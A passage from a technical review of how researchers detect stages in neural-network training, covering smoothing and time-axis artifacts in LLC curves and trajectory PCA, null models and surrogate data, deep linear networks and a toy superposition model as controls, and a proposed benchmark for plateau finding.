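The theorem limits the number of extrema, but it doesn't show that the remaining ones are real or stay in place. It also assumes a Gaussian kernel of constant width. A simple moving average, which gives equal weight to every point in a window, can create new extrema as the window widens.

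### Smoothing also moves and removes real turning points

Suppose a noiseless curve rises in a straight line to a corner at step 10,000 and then falls a third as steeply. A kernel centred on the corner covers equal lengths of the steep rise and the gentle fall, so the smoothed curve is still rising there and peaks 0.67w later. This moves the boundary to step 11,700 with w = 0.1 decades and to step 15,900 with w = 0.3.

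A short dip can disappear altogether. Stage LM3, in which the LLC falls by 1.57, lasts from step 6,500 to step 8,500, which is only 0.117 decades. Let L be the distance between the maximum at the start of such a dip and the minimum at its end. If the curve around them is a cubic, its slope is proportional to x² − L²/4, where x is the distance from the midpoint. A Gaussian kernel changes x² to x² + w², so the slope is never negative once w exceeds L/2. For LM3, this happens at 0.058 decades, or about 1,000 steps. (Replacing the cubic with three straight lines, based on the reported changes in LM2, LM3 and LM4, gives 0.060.)

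Slightly above this width, the maximum and minimum merge into one near-plateau. As the kernel widens further, the slope there rises above the tolerance and the near-plateau disappears too. A little extra smoothing would therefore reduce the language model from five stages to four, and then possibly to three. LM3 appeared in all five runs, so it may well be real, but a researcher who used a wider smoother would have missed it.

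Smoothing raises a similar problem for trajectory PCA. In their 2024 preprint, Hoogland and colleagues ask whether the turns in their plots are real or come from the smoother. For the language model, they used a Gaussian kernel whose width grew from 50 at the start to 160 at step 30,000. Between steps 1,000 and 30,000, the step number grew 30-fold but the width grew at most 3.2-fold, so the kernel became at least nine times narrower in log time.

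To address this, they rely only on forms, the points around which the curve turns in all the component plots at once. This gives some protection, but the three plots aren't independent, because they pair up only three components and so each component appears in two plots. Two further checks are more convincing. One measures the distance at each checkpoint from the network's unsmoothed outputs to the form, and this distance levels off at its minimum, as it should.

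The other check is that, at a form, each component's score must either be at a turning point or equal the form's coordinate. In the language model, the three scores that weren't near a turning point were 109, −31 and 33, against coordinates of 99, −21 and 33. These checks make it unlikely that the smoother created the turns, but they don't rule out a random walk, whose principal components turn without any smoothing.

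### What changes when the time axis changes

By the chain rule, the slope with respect to ln t is t times the slope with respect to t. Since t is positive, both slopes are zero at the same steps, so a curve's maxima and minima fall at the same steps on either axis. A near-plateau can move, because it depends on where the slope is smallest, and multiplying by t can change where that is.

Consider an LLC curve that follows

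100 + t/1000 − 1000/t

from step 100 to step 10,000. It rises smoothly from 90.1 to 109.9. Its slope per step is 1/1000 + 1000/t², which decreases throughout and has no local minimum, so the plateau method finds no boundary whatever the tolerance. Per unit of ln t, the slope is t/1000 + 1000/t. This falls from 10.1 to 2 at step 1,000 and then climbs back to 10.1. With a tolerance of 3, the method would draw a boundary at step 1,000.

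Switching to a log time axis can also remove a minimum in the slope. For example, if the slope per step is proportional to 1 + (t/1000 − 1)², where t is the step number, it has a minimum at step 1,000, but the slope in log time increases throughout.

The choice of axis also affects which near-plateaus count, because a fixed tolerance in log time allows a smaller slope per step later in training. A tolerance of 2 per unit of ln t allows a slope of 0.002 per step at step 1,000, but only 0.00004 at step 50,000. In the language model, the LLC rises on average 75 times as fast in LM2 as in LM5 when time is measured in steps, but only 7 times as fast in log time. On a linear axis, a tolerance strict enough to avoid splitting LM2 could still count every slow stretch in LM5 as a near-plateau.

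Even turning points stay in the same place on linear and log time axes only if both analyses differentiate the same smoothed curve. A kernel 0.1 decades wide averages over about 230 steps at step 1,000 and 11,500 steps at step 50,000, while a kernel with a fixed width in steps averages over the same number throughout the run. Researchers who smooth on different axes will therefore get different turning points, for the reasons given in the last section.

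### Too few checkpoints make gradual change look abrupt

Plots usually join neighbouring checkpoints with straight lines, so any bend that fits between two checkpoints looks like a corner. If a training path turns steadily through 90 degrees over 2,000 steps, a plot with a checkpoint every 200 steps shows about ten corners of 9 degrees each, and the turn looks round. With a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, the same turn may appear as two corners of 45 degrees.

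Hoogland and colleagues attribute the sharp point in the 2022 PCA plots to wide gaps between checkpoints. The point looks rounded in their own plots. They warn that logarithmic spacing can also make a curve look sharp, because it leaves wide gaps later in training, where an important change may fall.

Developmental psychologists have the same problem because they can observe children only so often. In *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008) measured how sparse observation distorts daily records of 32 motor skills from infants' first 18 months. They deleted observations to simulate intervals of 2 to 31 days, then interpolated across the gaps. Skills that had come and gone from day to day now seemed to appear in a single step, and estimates of the age at which they began became less accurate. The distortion was severe when the interval was longer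 than a week.

Observing too rarely can make a gradual change look like a sudden step. If a child spends three weeks able to stand on some days but not others, a researcher who visits once a month may find that the child can't stand at one visit and can at the next. A language model's accuracy on a small test could fluctuate in the same way between widely spaced checkpoints.

Repeating Adolph and colleagues' experiment on a training run would take little compute. A researcher could remove half of the language model's existing LLC estimates, then four fifths, and run the plateau method again each time. A boundary that moves by more than the new spacing, or disappears, depends on the checkpoints.

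Checkpoint spacing also affects how well a smoother works. In the language model, checkpoints 100 steps apart give about 23 per decade around step 1,000 and 690 around step 30,000. If the noise and the smoothing width in log time are the same at both points, the estimated slope is 5.5 times as noisy around step 1,000. The smoother therefore averages few checkpoints near the first boundary, at step 900, although the LLC's steep rise on either side makes false turning points less likely there.

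### Reusing the same random noise

Hoogland and colleagues reset the random seed before each LLC estimate, so the sampler gets the same noise and data batches at every checkpoint. They report that this smooths the curve without changing its overall shape. When they compared estimates with and without the reset for a regression model, the difference was barely noticeable except towards the end of training, where the uncertain last stage, LR5, lies.

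Reusing the noise can make the plateau method's slopes more accurate, because the method depends on differences between checkpoints and positively correlated errors partly cancel when subtracted. If the errors at two neighbouring checkpoints have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With σ = 4.2, this is 5.9 for independent errors, 1.9 for ρ = 0.9 and 0.6 for ρ = 0.99.

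But a smooth curve then no longer means that the errors are small. Each estimate is as uncertain as before, and its error changes slowly because the same random push has a gradually different effect as the network and its loss landscape change. The curve may therefore drift away from the true value and back, which looks like a turning point. An analyst who estimates the noise from differences between neighbouring checkpoints will also underestimate it. The 0.39/w rule no longer applies, because it assumes independent noise.

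The usual error bars don't help much with this. The study shows the standard deviation over ten sampling chains, which Hoogland and colleagues expect to be large, and reports a much smaller variation of 4.2 between seeds. Both describe how far the LLC might be off at one checkpoint, but boundaries depend on how the errors at different checkpoints are correlated. A whole curve could be 4 units too high without moving any boundary, while a drift of 1 unit in the wrong place could add one.

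One way to find out is to recompute the whole curve many times, with a new seed each time, and run the plateau method on every version. This takes a lot of compute, since the original estimates used about 200 GPU-hours for the two-layer language model and up to 72 CPU-hours for each regression run.

If the researchers kept the separate estimates from each chain, they can use less compute by resampling those estimates instead of running the sampler again. Each chain receives the same noise at every checkpoint, so it provides its own LLC curve. The language model has 20 of these curves. A researcher can draw 20 at random, with repeats allowed, average them and find the boundaries, then repeat this a thousand times. The spread of the boundaries shows how much they depend on the sampler's noise, but it leaves out any bias that all the chains share and any difference between training runs.

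### Ways to show how much the boundaries depend on the settings

The simplest remedy is to report the boundaries at many smoothing widths instead of one. The researcher plots each boundary, with the training step on the horizontal axis and the width on the vertical axis. With a Gaussian kernel, each turning point traces a line that shifts sideways as the width increases and ends where a maximum meets a minimum.

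Long lines are better evidence than short ones, but noise produces some long lines too. The number of extrema in flat noise is proportional to 1/w, and widening the kernel creates no new ones, so one in six of the extrema present at w = 0.05 survives to w = 0.3. A short line can also be real, as LM3 may be.

A significance test would help to separate these cases. *SiZer for exploration of structures in curves* (Chaudhuri and Marron, 1999) introduced one that covers all positions and smoothing widths together. For each position and width, SiZer (short for "significant zero crossings of derivatives") calculates a confidence interval for the slope of the smoothed curve and colours a map to show whether the curve is significantly rising, significantly falling or neither. A maximum counts as significant at a given width if the curve rises significantly before it and falls significantly after it.

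The intervals have to be wider than usual because the map contains hundreds of tests. In the earlier example, with 100 checkpoints per decade and noise of 2, a kernel of 0.1 decades leaves about ten nearly independent stretches of curve. The slope must then exceed about 6.6 per decade to be significant. LM2's rise of 26 per decade is well above that threshold, but LM5's 3.8 is below it.

Doubling the kernel's width lowers the threshold to 2.2, which LM5 would pass. But LM5 is only 0.47 decades long, so even with the kernel centered on its midpoint, an eighth of the kernel's weight would fall on LM4, where the LLC rises much faster. A map that covers many widths shows this trade-off, which can't be seen in a single smoothed curve.

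SiZer suits turning points better than near-plateaus. Where the slope isn't significantly different from zero, the curve may be flat or the data may be too noisy to tell. To support a near-plateau, a researcher would need to test the second derivative in the same way to show that the slope decreases and then increases again. The researcher would also need a confidence interval for the slope that lies entirely within the tolerance.

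Park, Hannig and Kang mention later versions of SiZer, including one that detects jumps, one with improved inference that reduces unexpected features in the map, and several Bayesian versions. For LLC curves that reuse the sampler's noise, standard errors should come from resampled chains, because formulas that assume independent noise would be wrong.

Boundary dates should also have error bars. For a boundary at a maximum or minimum, the error in the date is roughly the error in the slope divided by the curve's second derivative. Suppose the error in the slope is 2.4 per decade and the maximum is at step 10,000. If the slope falls from +20 to −10 over 0.3 decades, a 95% interval runs from about step 9,000 to step 11,100. If it falls from +5 to −5 over a whole decade, the interval runs from about step 3,400 to step 29,000, which is too wide to match the boundary to an event at step 10,000.

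Psychologists also study when a change starts or stops, which McNeish (2023) notes is a common question in research on development. Preacher and Hancock (2015) discuss rewriting growth models so that a quantity of interest becomes a parameter. For example, a U-shaped curve can be written as a + b(t − t*)², where t* is the time of its minimum. Fitting the model then estimates t* directly, with a standard error, and t* can vary between individuals.

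In training, each run would have its own t*. With five runs, a 95% interval for the average t* extends 1.24 standard deviations either side of the mean. But the formula assumes a minimum exists, so a narrow interval is evidence about when a boundary falls, not about whether it separates two stages of training.

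## What have null models and synthetic controls shown?

A change-point method that cuts a straight line into 17 segments can invent stages, but that result doesn't show how many of the boundaries it finds in a particular training run are spurious. To find out, a researcher needs a null model that resembles the run in everything except its stages, and controls with planted stages to check that the method detects real ones.

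### How to build a fair null

The earlier example with 200 surrogate curves followed the usual procedure of calculating the same statistic for the real series and for many surrogates made without stages. According to *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026), if the real value is typical of the surrogates, either the null process adequately describes the data or the statistic can't distinguish the two.

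For a training curve, the surrogates should keep the overall trend, the size and autocorrelation of the noise, and the checkpoint times. The trend is the hardest to get right because any stages are part of it. A flexible smoother would copy every pause in the real curve into the surrogates, so a segmentation method would find as many boundaries in them as in the real run, whether or not the run had stages. Fitting a formula whose curve can't pause is safer, such as a power law plus a constant for the loss, or a single logistic rise in log time for the LLC.

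A rigid null trend can also hide real stages. Suppose the real curve is a staircase with steps of height 10 and the null trend is the straight line through it. The staircase departs from the line by up to 5 units, with a standard deviation of 2.9. If the true noise has a standard deviation of 2, a researcher who estimates it from the residuals will get 3.5. The residuals will also be strongly autocorrelated, so the surrogates will contain slow waves that look like stages, and the test will tend to miss the real ones. It is better to measure the noise separately, for example by repeating each LLC estimate with new sampler seeds.

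In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) measured how much the treatment of a trend can matter in data recorded during training. They trained agents to play two simple games, then tested whether pairs of agents influenced each other. Their test used transfer entropy, which measures how much one series helps to predict another. The agents in each pair came from separate runs and had never interacted, so the true influence was zero. But every agent explored less as training went on, so their behaviour drifted.

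The test found influence in 100% of pairs in one game and 99.95% in the other when the null was made by shuffling one agent's actions over the whole run, which removes the drift. Shifting one series in time, which keeps its shape but moves the drift, gave 100% and 98.2%. Shuffling only within short blocks of training time, which leaves the drift in place, gave 5.25% and 5.5%, close to the intended 5%. Each rate comes from 2,000 pairs over 100 seeds.

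In this experiment, which didn't involve stages, the same statistic on the same data had a false-positive rate of 100% or 5% depending on the null. But when a real influence built up slowly, the block shuffle included it in the null and detected less of it than a test that discarded the drifting part of the run. A null that follows the trend closely could also cause a test to miss a slow stage.

The autocorrelation of the noise should depend on the training time between estimates, not on the number of checkpoints between them. An Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a steady pull back to a mean, gives such noise, with a correlation of e^(−d/τ) between values d steps apart, where τ is a time constant. If estimates 100 steps apart have a correlation of 0.9, then τ is about 950 steps, and estimates 5,000 steps apart have a correlation of only 0.005. The regression model's evenly spaced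 checkpoints are 5,000 steps apart, while its early ones are much closer together. Giving every pair of neighbouring checkpoints the same correlation would therefore put too much slow noise late in the run or too little early on.

### What different nulls preserve

Phase randomisation is the most common way to make surrogates in research on early warnings of tipping points, according to *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026). It splits a series into waves of different frequencies and shifts each wave by a random amount without changing its size, which preserves the variance and the linear autocorrelation. For recordings of brain activity, *Using Information Geometry to Characterize Higher-Order Interactions in EEG* (2025) used a refined version that also keeps the distribution of values. Its surrogates had the same numbers of channels, trials and participants as the real data and went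 through the same filtering. Surrogate training curves should likewise be smoothed with the same method and settings as the real curve.

But phase randomisation destroys a trend. One long wave carries 61% of the variance in a straight rise. After random shifts, that wave goes up and down, and the surrogate ends near the level where it began, so it must turn at least once, although the original never did. A plateau finder would draw more boundaries on these surrogates than on a real curve that rises steadily, which would make real stages look unremarkable. The method should be used only on the residuals left after removing the trend. *From trends to optimized forecasts* adds that it may be unsuitable for data with gaps, and that surrogates in which each value depends on the previous two may sometimes work better.

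One null model is a sum of decaying exponentials, which declines steadily with several time constants. On a linear time axis, the curve always becomes shallower, so a plateau finder has no local minimum in steepness to detect. In log time, each exponential becomes a smooth step. With two exponentials of equal amplitude and time constants of 100 and 10,000 steps, the steepness falls to about a fifth of its peak near step 650 and then rises again. This null is therefore a demanding test of plateau finding in log time.

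For trajectory PCA, the null model has to be a path through many dimensions. One option is a random walk with the network's own step sizes, which has no preferred direction. An Ornstein-Uhlenbeck path suits the period when a network has settled near a minimum.

Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, designed surrogate data to test whether an apparent pattern in recordings of many neurons is just a by-product of simpler features. The surrogates keep these features, which are the means and the covariances across times, neurons and experimental conditions, but are otherwise as random as possible.

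If these surrogates are built from model outputs instead of neurons, they preserve too much of the data's structure to test whether a turning point is meaningful. The PCA scores over time depend only on the covariances between checkpoints, so surrogates with the same covariances have nearly the same score curves and turn at nearly the same steps, whether or not anything happened there. They are better suited to testing claims about structure beyond the covariances, such as the claim that several runs follow a common rule of motion.

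| Null | What it keeps | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid trend plus Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise | trend, noise size, autocorrelation, checkpoint times | change-point detection, plateau finding |
| Sum of exponentials | steady decline at several speeds | plateau finding in log time, sloping segments |
| Random walk with measured step sizes | distance moved between checkpoints | trajectory PCA |
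| Ornstein-Uhlenbeck path | wandering around a fixed point | trajectory PCA late in training |
| Phase-randomised series | variance and linear autocorrelation | residuals without a trend |
| Elsayed and Cunningham's surrogates | means and covariances | structure beyond covariances, but not turns |

### Deep linear networks as positive controls

A deep linear network can only compute a linear function of its input, but it learns nonlinearly because its layers multiply one another. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) found exact solutions to the equations that describe this learning in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*.

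In the simplest case, the relationship between inputs and outputs separates into independent patterns, or modes, each with a strength s. A two-layer network represents a mode with one number in each layer, u and v, and their product a = uv is the strength it has learned so far. Gradient descent on the squared error (s − uv)²/2 gives

τ du/dt = v(s − uv) and τ dv/dt = u(s − uv),

where τ is one over the learning rate. If u and v start out equal, they stay equal, and

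τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

The solution is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s / [1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)],

where a₀ is the starting strength. The mode is half learned at

t* = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1),

and the rise from 10% to 90% takes (τ/s) ln 9. A strong mode is learned sooner and faster than a weak one. A smaller a₀ delays every mode without making its rise any slower, so it lengthens the quiet period.

A researcher can therefore choose in advance when each mode will be learned. The table shows three two-mode networks with τ = 1,000 steps and a₀ = 0.001. The last column shows how fast the loss falls during the pause, as a share of its peak speed in the second drop.

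| Mode strengths | Half learned at steps | Steps from 10% to 90% | Speed in the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 1,037 and 3,453 | 549 and 2,197 | 19% |
| 2 and 1 | 1,900 and 3,453 | 1,099 and 2,197 | 90% |
| 1 and 0.8 | 3,453 and 4,177 | 2,197 and 2,747 | no pause |

In the first network, the loss drops twice, with a clear pause between the drops. In the third, it falls smoothly, even though the network learns two modes at different times. A good method should draw a boundary in the first network and none in the third. Deep linear networks are more useful than a simple positive control because the researcher can move the modes closer together and see at what distance a method stops separating them.

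Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, extended this kind of solution to a simplified transformer. It has one layer and leaves out the nonlinear step in attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different positions in its input. They trained it on linear regression in context. Each mode is now a direction in the input data, with variance s. Its learned strength follows

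a(t) = a∞ / [1 + (a∞/a₀ − 1)e^(−2t/τₛ)], with τₛ = 1/(ηPs²),

where a∞ is the final strength, η the learning rate and P the number of regression tasks in the training set.

The time constant is inversely proportional to the square of the variance, so a direction with half the variance takes about four times as long to learn. The predicted parameters and loss closely matched simulations, including the plateaus and the steep drops between them. The derivation assumes small learning rates, long contexts, and tasks whose main directions match those of the inputs. Mainali and Teixeira also used the curvature of several training measures to look for separate timescales in nonlinear transformers, but there is no exact solution to check those results against.

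The regression transformer that Hoogland and colleagues studied had inputs with the same variance in all four directions. According to the formula, a linear transformer trained on these inputs would learn every direction with the same time constant. A tenfold difference in starting strength would shift a rise by 1.15τₛ, but each rise takes 2.2τₛ to go from 10% to 90%, so two of them would merge without a pause. If a segmentation method found several stages in this linear transformer, they could not come from learning the four directions one by one. The real network is nonlinear and has two layers, so it may have stages for other reasons, but the linear one would be a convenient control.

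### Known solutions in a toy model of superposition

Deep linear networks give exact times for changes in the loss, but a small autoencoder allows a more direct check on the LLC. Chen, Lau and colleagues studied one in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). It compresses six inputs into two hidden numbers and then reconstructs them. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. This autoencoder has 18 parameters and represents each input as an arrow in the plane of the two hidden numbers.

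Chen and colleagues proved that certain arrangements of the arrows are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero. In these arrangements, four, five or six of the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. They calculated the LLC exactly for three of these arrangements. The variant "5+" has five corners and one positive bias (a constant added to an output), which must take a specific value.

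| Arrangement | Loss | Exact LLC | Estimated LLC (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 corners | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 (0.85) |
| 5+ | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.27) |
| 6 corners | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.59) |

The estimates are all too high, by between 0.5 and 1.4, but they correctly give the five-cornered arrangement the lowest value. The change from 5 to 5+ should be 1.5, but the estimate is 2.2. For this network, the estimator gives the correct direction of a change but only a rough size.

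In the training experiments, the network started near a four-cornered arrangement and trained for 4,500 epochs. Its loss plateaued at the values calculated for the known arrangements, and the arrangement of the arrows visibly changed between plateaus. Chen and colleagues estimated the LLC every 30 epochs and found that it jumped at each of these transitions, while the loss fell. This is the best evidence so far that a change in the LLC can mark a real change of regime, because the arrangements before and after each transition are known independently of the LLC.

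But the curves over training are less reliable than the table. For the table, Chen and colleagues chose the sampler's step size separately for each group of arrangements, over a hundredfold range, and discarded samplers that escaped to a lower loss. For the curves, they used the same settings throughout, because nobody knows during training which arrangement comes next. These settings sometimes gave negative estimates at very degenerate arrangements.

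The Bayesian theory behind the LLC also predicts a transition in this model that Chen and colleagues never saw in ordinary training. The free-energy formula puts this transition, from five to six corners, at about 601 examples, and sampling from the Bayesian posterior showed it between 600 and 700.

In the toy model, the LLC stays level for a long time and then jumps. The plateau method draws its boundaries in the level periods, so it could find every transition and still put each boundary hundreds of epochs from the nearest jump. Anyone scoring the method therefore has to specify whether a boundary should fall on a transition or between two of them.

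Only about a quarter of the 30 seeds that Chen and colleagues tried had a transition. The other seeds can serve as a negative control because they used the same network, data and sampler. Running a plateau finder on the LLC curves from those seeds would show how many boundaries it marks when the arrangement of the arrows never changes.

### Networks that should have no stages

A trained negative control is more realistic than a simulated curve because its noise comes from real training and real LLC estimates. One such control is a network trained in the kernel regime, where the parameters move so little that the outputs respond to them almost linearly. Very wide networks can train this way. With a squared-error loss, the network's error in each mode then shrinks as e^(−κt), where κ is the mode's learning rate.

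All modes start improving at the first step, rather than one after another as in a deep linear network. If there are also no large gaps between the rates at which they improve, the loss falls smoothly, with no stages for a segmentation method to discover.

The same network would be a severe test of the LLC method. Its loss landscape is close to a quadratic bowl whose curvature stays the same throughout training, so the true LLC doesn't change, and any stages in the estimated curve would come from the estimator. The estimate can still rise because the downward bias from the gradient fades as the network approaches the minimum.

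Trajectory PCA would also find a turn in a smooth path with no stages. Suppose a network's outputs start equally far from their final values along two perpendicular directions and approach them with time constants of 5,000 and 25,000 steps. Over a run of 50,000 evenly sampled steps, the second principal component turns at about step 11,500, though nothing distinctive happens there. If the PCA is repeated on only the first 25,000 steps, the turn moves to about step 8,000. Because the path is smooth and has a clear direction, this control catches false turns that a comparison with random walks might miss.

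The one-layer language model in the appendix of the two-transformer study is a negative control only for the stage in which induction heads form. It can't form them, which is why its path didn't pivot with the others in the PCA of Olsson and colleagues, but it does learn other things in sequence. At step 900, like the two-layer model, its predictions came closest to bigram statistics, which give the frequency of each token after the one before it. It also began to use token positions noticeably and suddenly improved on common longer phrases.

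Hoogland and colleagues note that the fall in the one-layer model's LLC just before this, between steps 400 and 900, resembles the fall during stage LM3 of the two-layer model, since a bump in the loss follows both. They associate LM3 with the formation of previous-token heads, which are part of the induction circuit. The one-layer model has no such circuit, so a fall in the LLC followed by a bump in the loss is not enough to identify one, and the two falls may have different causes.

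It would be useful to check whether the one-layer model also has the later boundaries, with plateaus near steps 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. If it did, induction heads could not explain them. Hoogland and colleagues compare only the early development of the two models. Comparing the two models' LLC curves directly would need some care, because the sampler used a spring three times as strong for the one-layer model, which triples the estimator's curvature threshold.

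### A test with known answers in self-supervised learning

Kakati's experiment with image encoders that lost part of what they had learned comes closest to a full test of change-point methods on real training runs. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The training was self-supervised, meaning it used no labels. It rewarded the encoder for giving similar outputs to two images with the same underlying factors, and for spreading its outputs over a standard normal distribution.

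A simulator generated the images from three factors, two for shape and one for energy. At each checkpoint, Kakati fitted a linear model to predict the factors from the features and measured its accuracy on new images. He calls the average accuracy readability. In nine of the ten runs with default settings, readability rose, then fell abruptly and never returned to its peak. Over the same period, the training loss kept falling.

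He counted a run as declining if its readability ended at least 0.07 below its peak. The onset was the first checkpoint after the peak at which readability had fallen by a fifth of the total drop. He chose this rule after looking at most of the runs, so the dates depend partly on his judgement, although the declines are large.

The test covered eleven signals that need no knowledge of the factors, some of them in several variants, and three alarm methods. Each method takes a standardised input v at each checkpoint:

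- CUSUM adds up departures in one direction, using S = max(0, S + v − 0.5), and keeps a second total with the sign of v reversed. Small fluctuations die away, while a lasting shift accumulates.
- EWMA keeps a moving average that favours recent values, A = 0.2v + 0.8A, and watches its size.
- Page–Hinkley keeps a running total of v − 0.5 and measures how far it has moved from its previous lowest or highest value.

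For CUSUM and EWMA, v measures the change since the last checkpoint. Kakati set each alarm threshold at 1.1 times the largest value the method reached on four control runs, which used a different distribution of shapes and didn't decline. He standardised the input in two ways. One compared each run with its own values between epochs 30 and 60. The other subtracted the typical change in the control runs at the same epoch, which is a null model with a realistic trend.

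An alarm counted as timely if it came within ten epochs of the onset. Of the 28 declining runs, 26 could be scored. Another 13 runs didn't decline. The table gives the best result for four signals. TwoNN estimates how many dimensions the features occupy, α-ReQ measures how unevenly they vary across directions, and SIGReg is the part of the training objective that keeps the outputs close to a normal distribution.

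| Signal | Timely alarms in 26 declines | Alarms in 13 runs without a decline |
|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | 9 | 6 or 7 |
| α-ReQ | 9 | 5 |
| SIGReg | 9 | 2 |
| LiDAR with redrawn shapes | 23 to 25 | at most 1 |

Training loss gave at most four timely alarms. The scores of nine look less impressive when compared with chance. Checkpoints were ten epochs apart, so the window for a timely alarm covered three of them. If a method raised its first alarm at a random checkpoint in every run, the alarm would fall in the window about 11% of the time in runs scored up to epoch 300, and 23% in those scored up to epoch 150. Chance alone would therefore give between three and six timely alarms in 26 runs. Those scores of nine are also the best of about 160 combinations of signal variant, alarm method and standardisation.

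The last row of the table shows that the alarm methods were not the main problem. LiDAR measures how evenly the differences between groups of images spread over the feature directions. Kakati first built the groups by mistake from images with the same energy but different shapes, which made the score sensitive to the energy information that the encoder was losing. CUSUM and EWMA caught nearly every decline with these groups, but at most one with the normal groups and the same control-based standardisation. Building the mistaken groups requires knowing the factors, so nobody could use this version to monitor an ordinary run.

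A change-point method can date stages only as well as the series it receives allows. Even a real, abrupt change in what a network represents may leave almost no trace in the usual training signals.

The result is weaker evidence about the accuracy of methods that divide a finished run. Kakati's methods had to raise an alarm using only the data up to that point, and the window included at most two checkpoints from the onset onwards. A method that uses the whole run can compare both sides of a change and may date it more accurately. Kakati didn't test the LLC or trajectory PCA, and all his declines come from one image generator and small encoders.

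### A benchmark for plateau finding and trajectory PCA

Nobody seems to have published a false-positive rate for plateau finding or trajectory PCA on matched smooth surrogates, though this is based on a brief search of preprints. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein came close when they compared their networks with simulated random walks, as did Hoogland and colleagues, but both groups compared the shapes of curves and didn't count boundaries. Measuring the rate would not be difficult, and most of the work needs no new large training runs.

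| Material | Number | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate LLC curves for each transformer, from each of three rigid trends | 1,000 per trend | no pauses or turns beyond those in the trend |
| Surrogate output paths for each transformer: random walks with measured step sizes, the same with drift, and sums of exponentials | 1,000 per type | no events |
| Networks in the kernel regime with a smooth spectrum | 100 | no stages |
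| Deep linear networks with two modes at six different spacings | 50 per spacing | dates from the formula |
| Toy model of superposition | 200 seeds | dates from the arrangement of the arrows |

The surrogates should use the original checkpoint times. With 1,000 surrogates, a true false-positive rate of 5% would usually be measured as between 3.6% and 6.4%. If the plateau finder drew no boundaries on the 100 kernel-regime networks, the researcher could be 95% confident that it draws them on fewer than 3% of such networks. With 50 networks per spacing, the researcher could measure a detection rate of 80% to within about 11 percentage points. If transitions are as frequent as Chen and colleagues saw, 200 seeds of the toy model should give around 50 runs with a transition and 150 without.

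The main outcome for the surrogates is the share with at least as many boundaries as the real run. The researcher should count near-plateaus and turning points separately. For trajectory PCA, she should count both single turns and the preprint's forms, and repeat the analysis with each path cut to half and to a quarter of its length.

The outcomes on the positive controls are precision, recall and the error in each boundary's timing. For the plateau method, a boundary could count as correct if it falls after one mode is 90% learned and before the next is 10% learned. In the deep linear network with strengths of 4 and 1, this interval runs from step 1,311 to step 2,355. With strengths of 2 and 1, the second mode passes 10% before the first reaches 90%, so no boundary would be correct. A turn in trajectory PCA should instead fall during a transition, because the outputs change direction then.

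Five smoothing widths, four tolerances and two time axes give 40 versions of the plateau method, and the best of them will look good by chance. The researcher should therefore choose one version using half of the controls, report its results on the other half, and publish the results for all 40. She should also run Hoogland and colleagues' exact settings, because they produced the five stages in each transformer.

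## Could overlapping, continuous learning produce the same boundaries?

Null models can show how many boundaries smooth change produces by default, but not what a network was learning when a boundary appeared. Hoogland and colleagues measured what the network was learning separately, and the match between their measurements and the LLC boundaries is the best argument that the plateau method discovers stages. The rival explanation is that a network learns many things along smooth, overlapping curves, and boundaries appear wherever those curves happen to leave a gap.

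### The case for discovery

Hoogland and colleagues compared the language model's predictions with bigram statistics throughout training. The two were closest at about step 900, the end of stage LM1, when the mismatch was only 0.3 nats (about 0.4 bits) above the lowest possible value. By then, the network was predicting mostly from the current token.

In LM2, the network began to use token order. The researchers tested this by zeroing its positional embeddings, the numbers that represent each token's position in the text. This made little difference at first but raised the loss more and more from LM2 onwards. Also in LM2, the network became much better at completing common sequences of three or four tokens. In LM3, two attention heads in the first layer attended increasingly to the previous token. In LM4, two heads in the second layer began to act as induction heads, and in-context learning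 improved.

The regression model developed similarly. During LR1, it learned to predict values near zero for every input, which is the best guess for a network that ignores the earlier pairs. In LR2, it learned to use those pairs. During LR3 and LR4, it got worse on unusually large inputs, while many weights in its final normalisation layer shrank to zero.

None of these measurements uses the LLC. The order also matches what Olsson and colleagues found in fully trained models of increasing depth, where a model without attention layers learns only bigrams and induction heads need two layers.

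One proponent of the method also reports having used the free-energy formula in mid-2023 to predict stages in which the LLC falls while the loss stays nearly constant. A successful prediction would be stronger evidence than a match found afterwards, and the regression model's training fits this one well. For each tenfold increase in training steps, its loss fell by only 0.14 in LR3 and 0.12 in LR4, compared with 1.4 in LR2, while the LLC fell by 12.3 in LR3 and 44.1 in LR4.

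LM3 fits the prediction badly because the language model's loss fell by 1.5 per decade in that stage, slightly faster than in LM2 or LM4. The prediction also described a kind of stage without specifying when it would occur, so it doesn't support a boundary at any particular step.

### Abilities that need several parts at once

*Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (Järviniemi, 2024), an explainer for the online forum LessWrong, describes the language model's development as a series of "discrete phases". Critics consider the phases only roughly discrete and offer a simpler explanation. Many abilities work only when several parts of a network are right at the same time, and a network learns such abilities along S-shaped curves.

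A small model shows why. Suppose the strength of an ability is the product of K numbers, each of which starts at 0.1 and has to reach 1. If all of them have the same value u, gradient descent on the squared error (1 − u^K)²/2 changes each one at the rate

du/dt = u^(K−1)(1 − u^K).

The factor u^(K−1) comes from the other numbers. While they are small, improving any one of them hardly helps, so learning is slow. As they grow, each increases the gradient for the rest, and learning speeds up. The table gives the time the ability takes to reach 10% of its full strength, and the time it takes to go from 10% to 90%.

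| Parts that must be right (K) | Time to reach 10% | Time from 10% to 90% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 48.6 | 1.8 | 27 |

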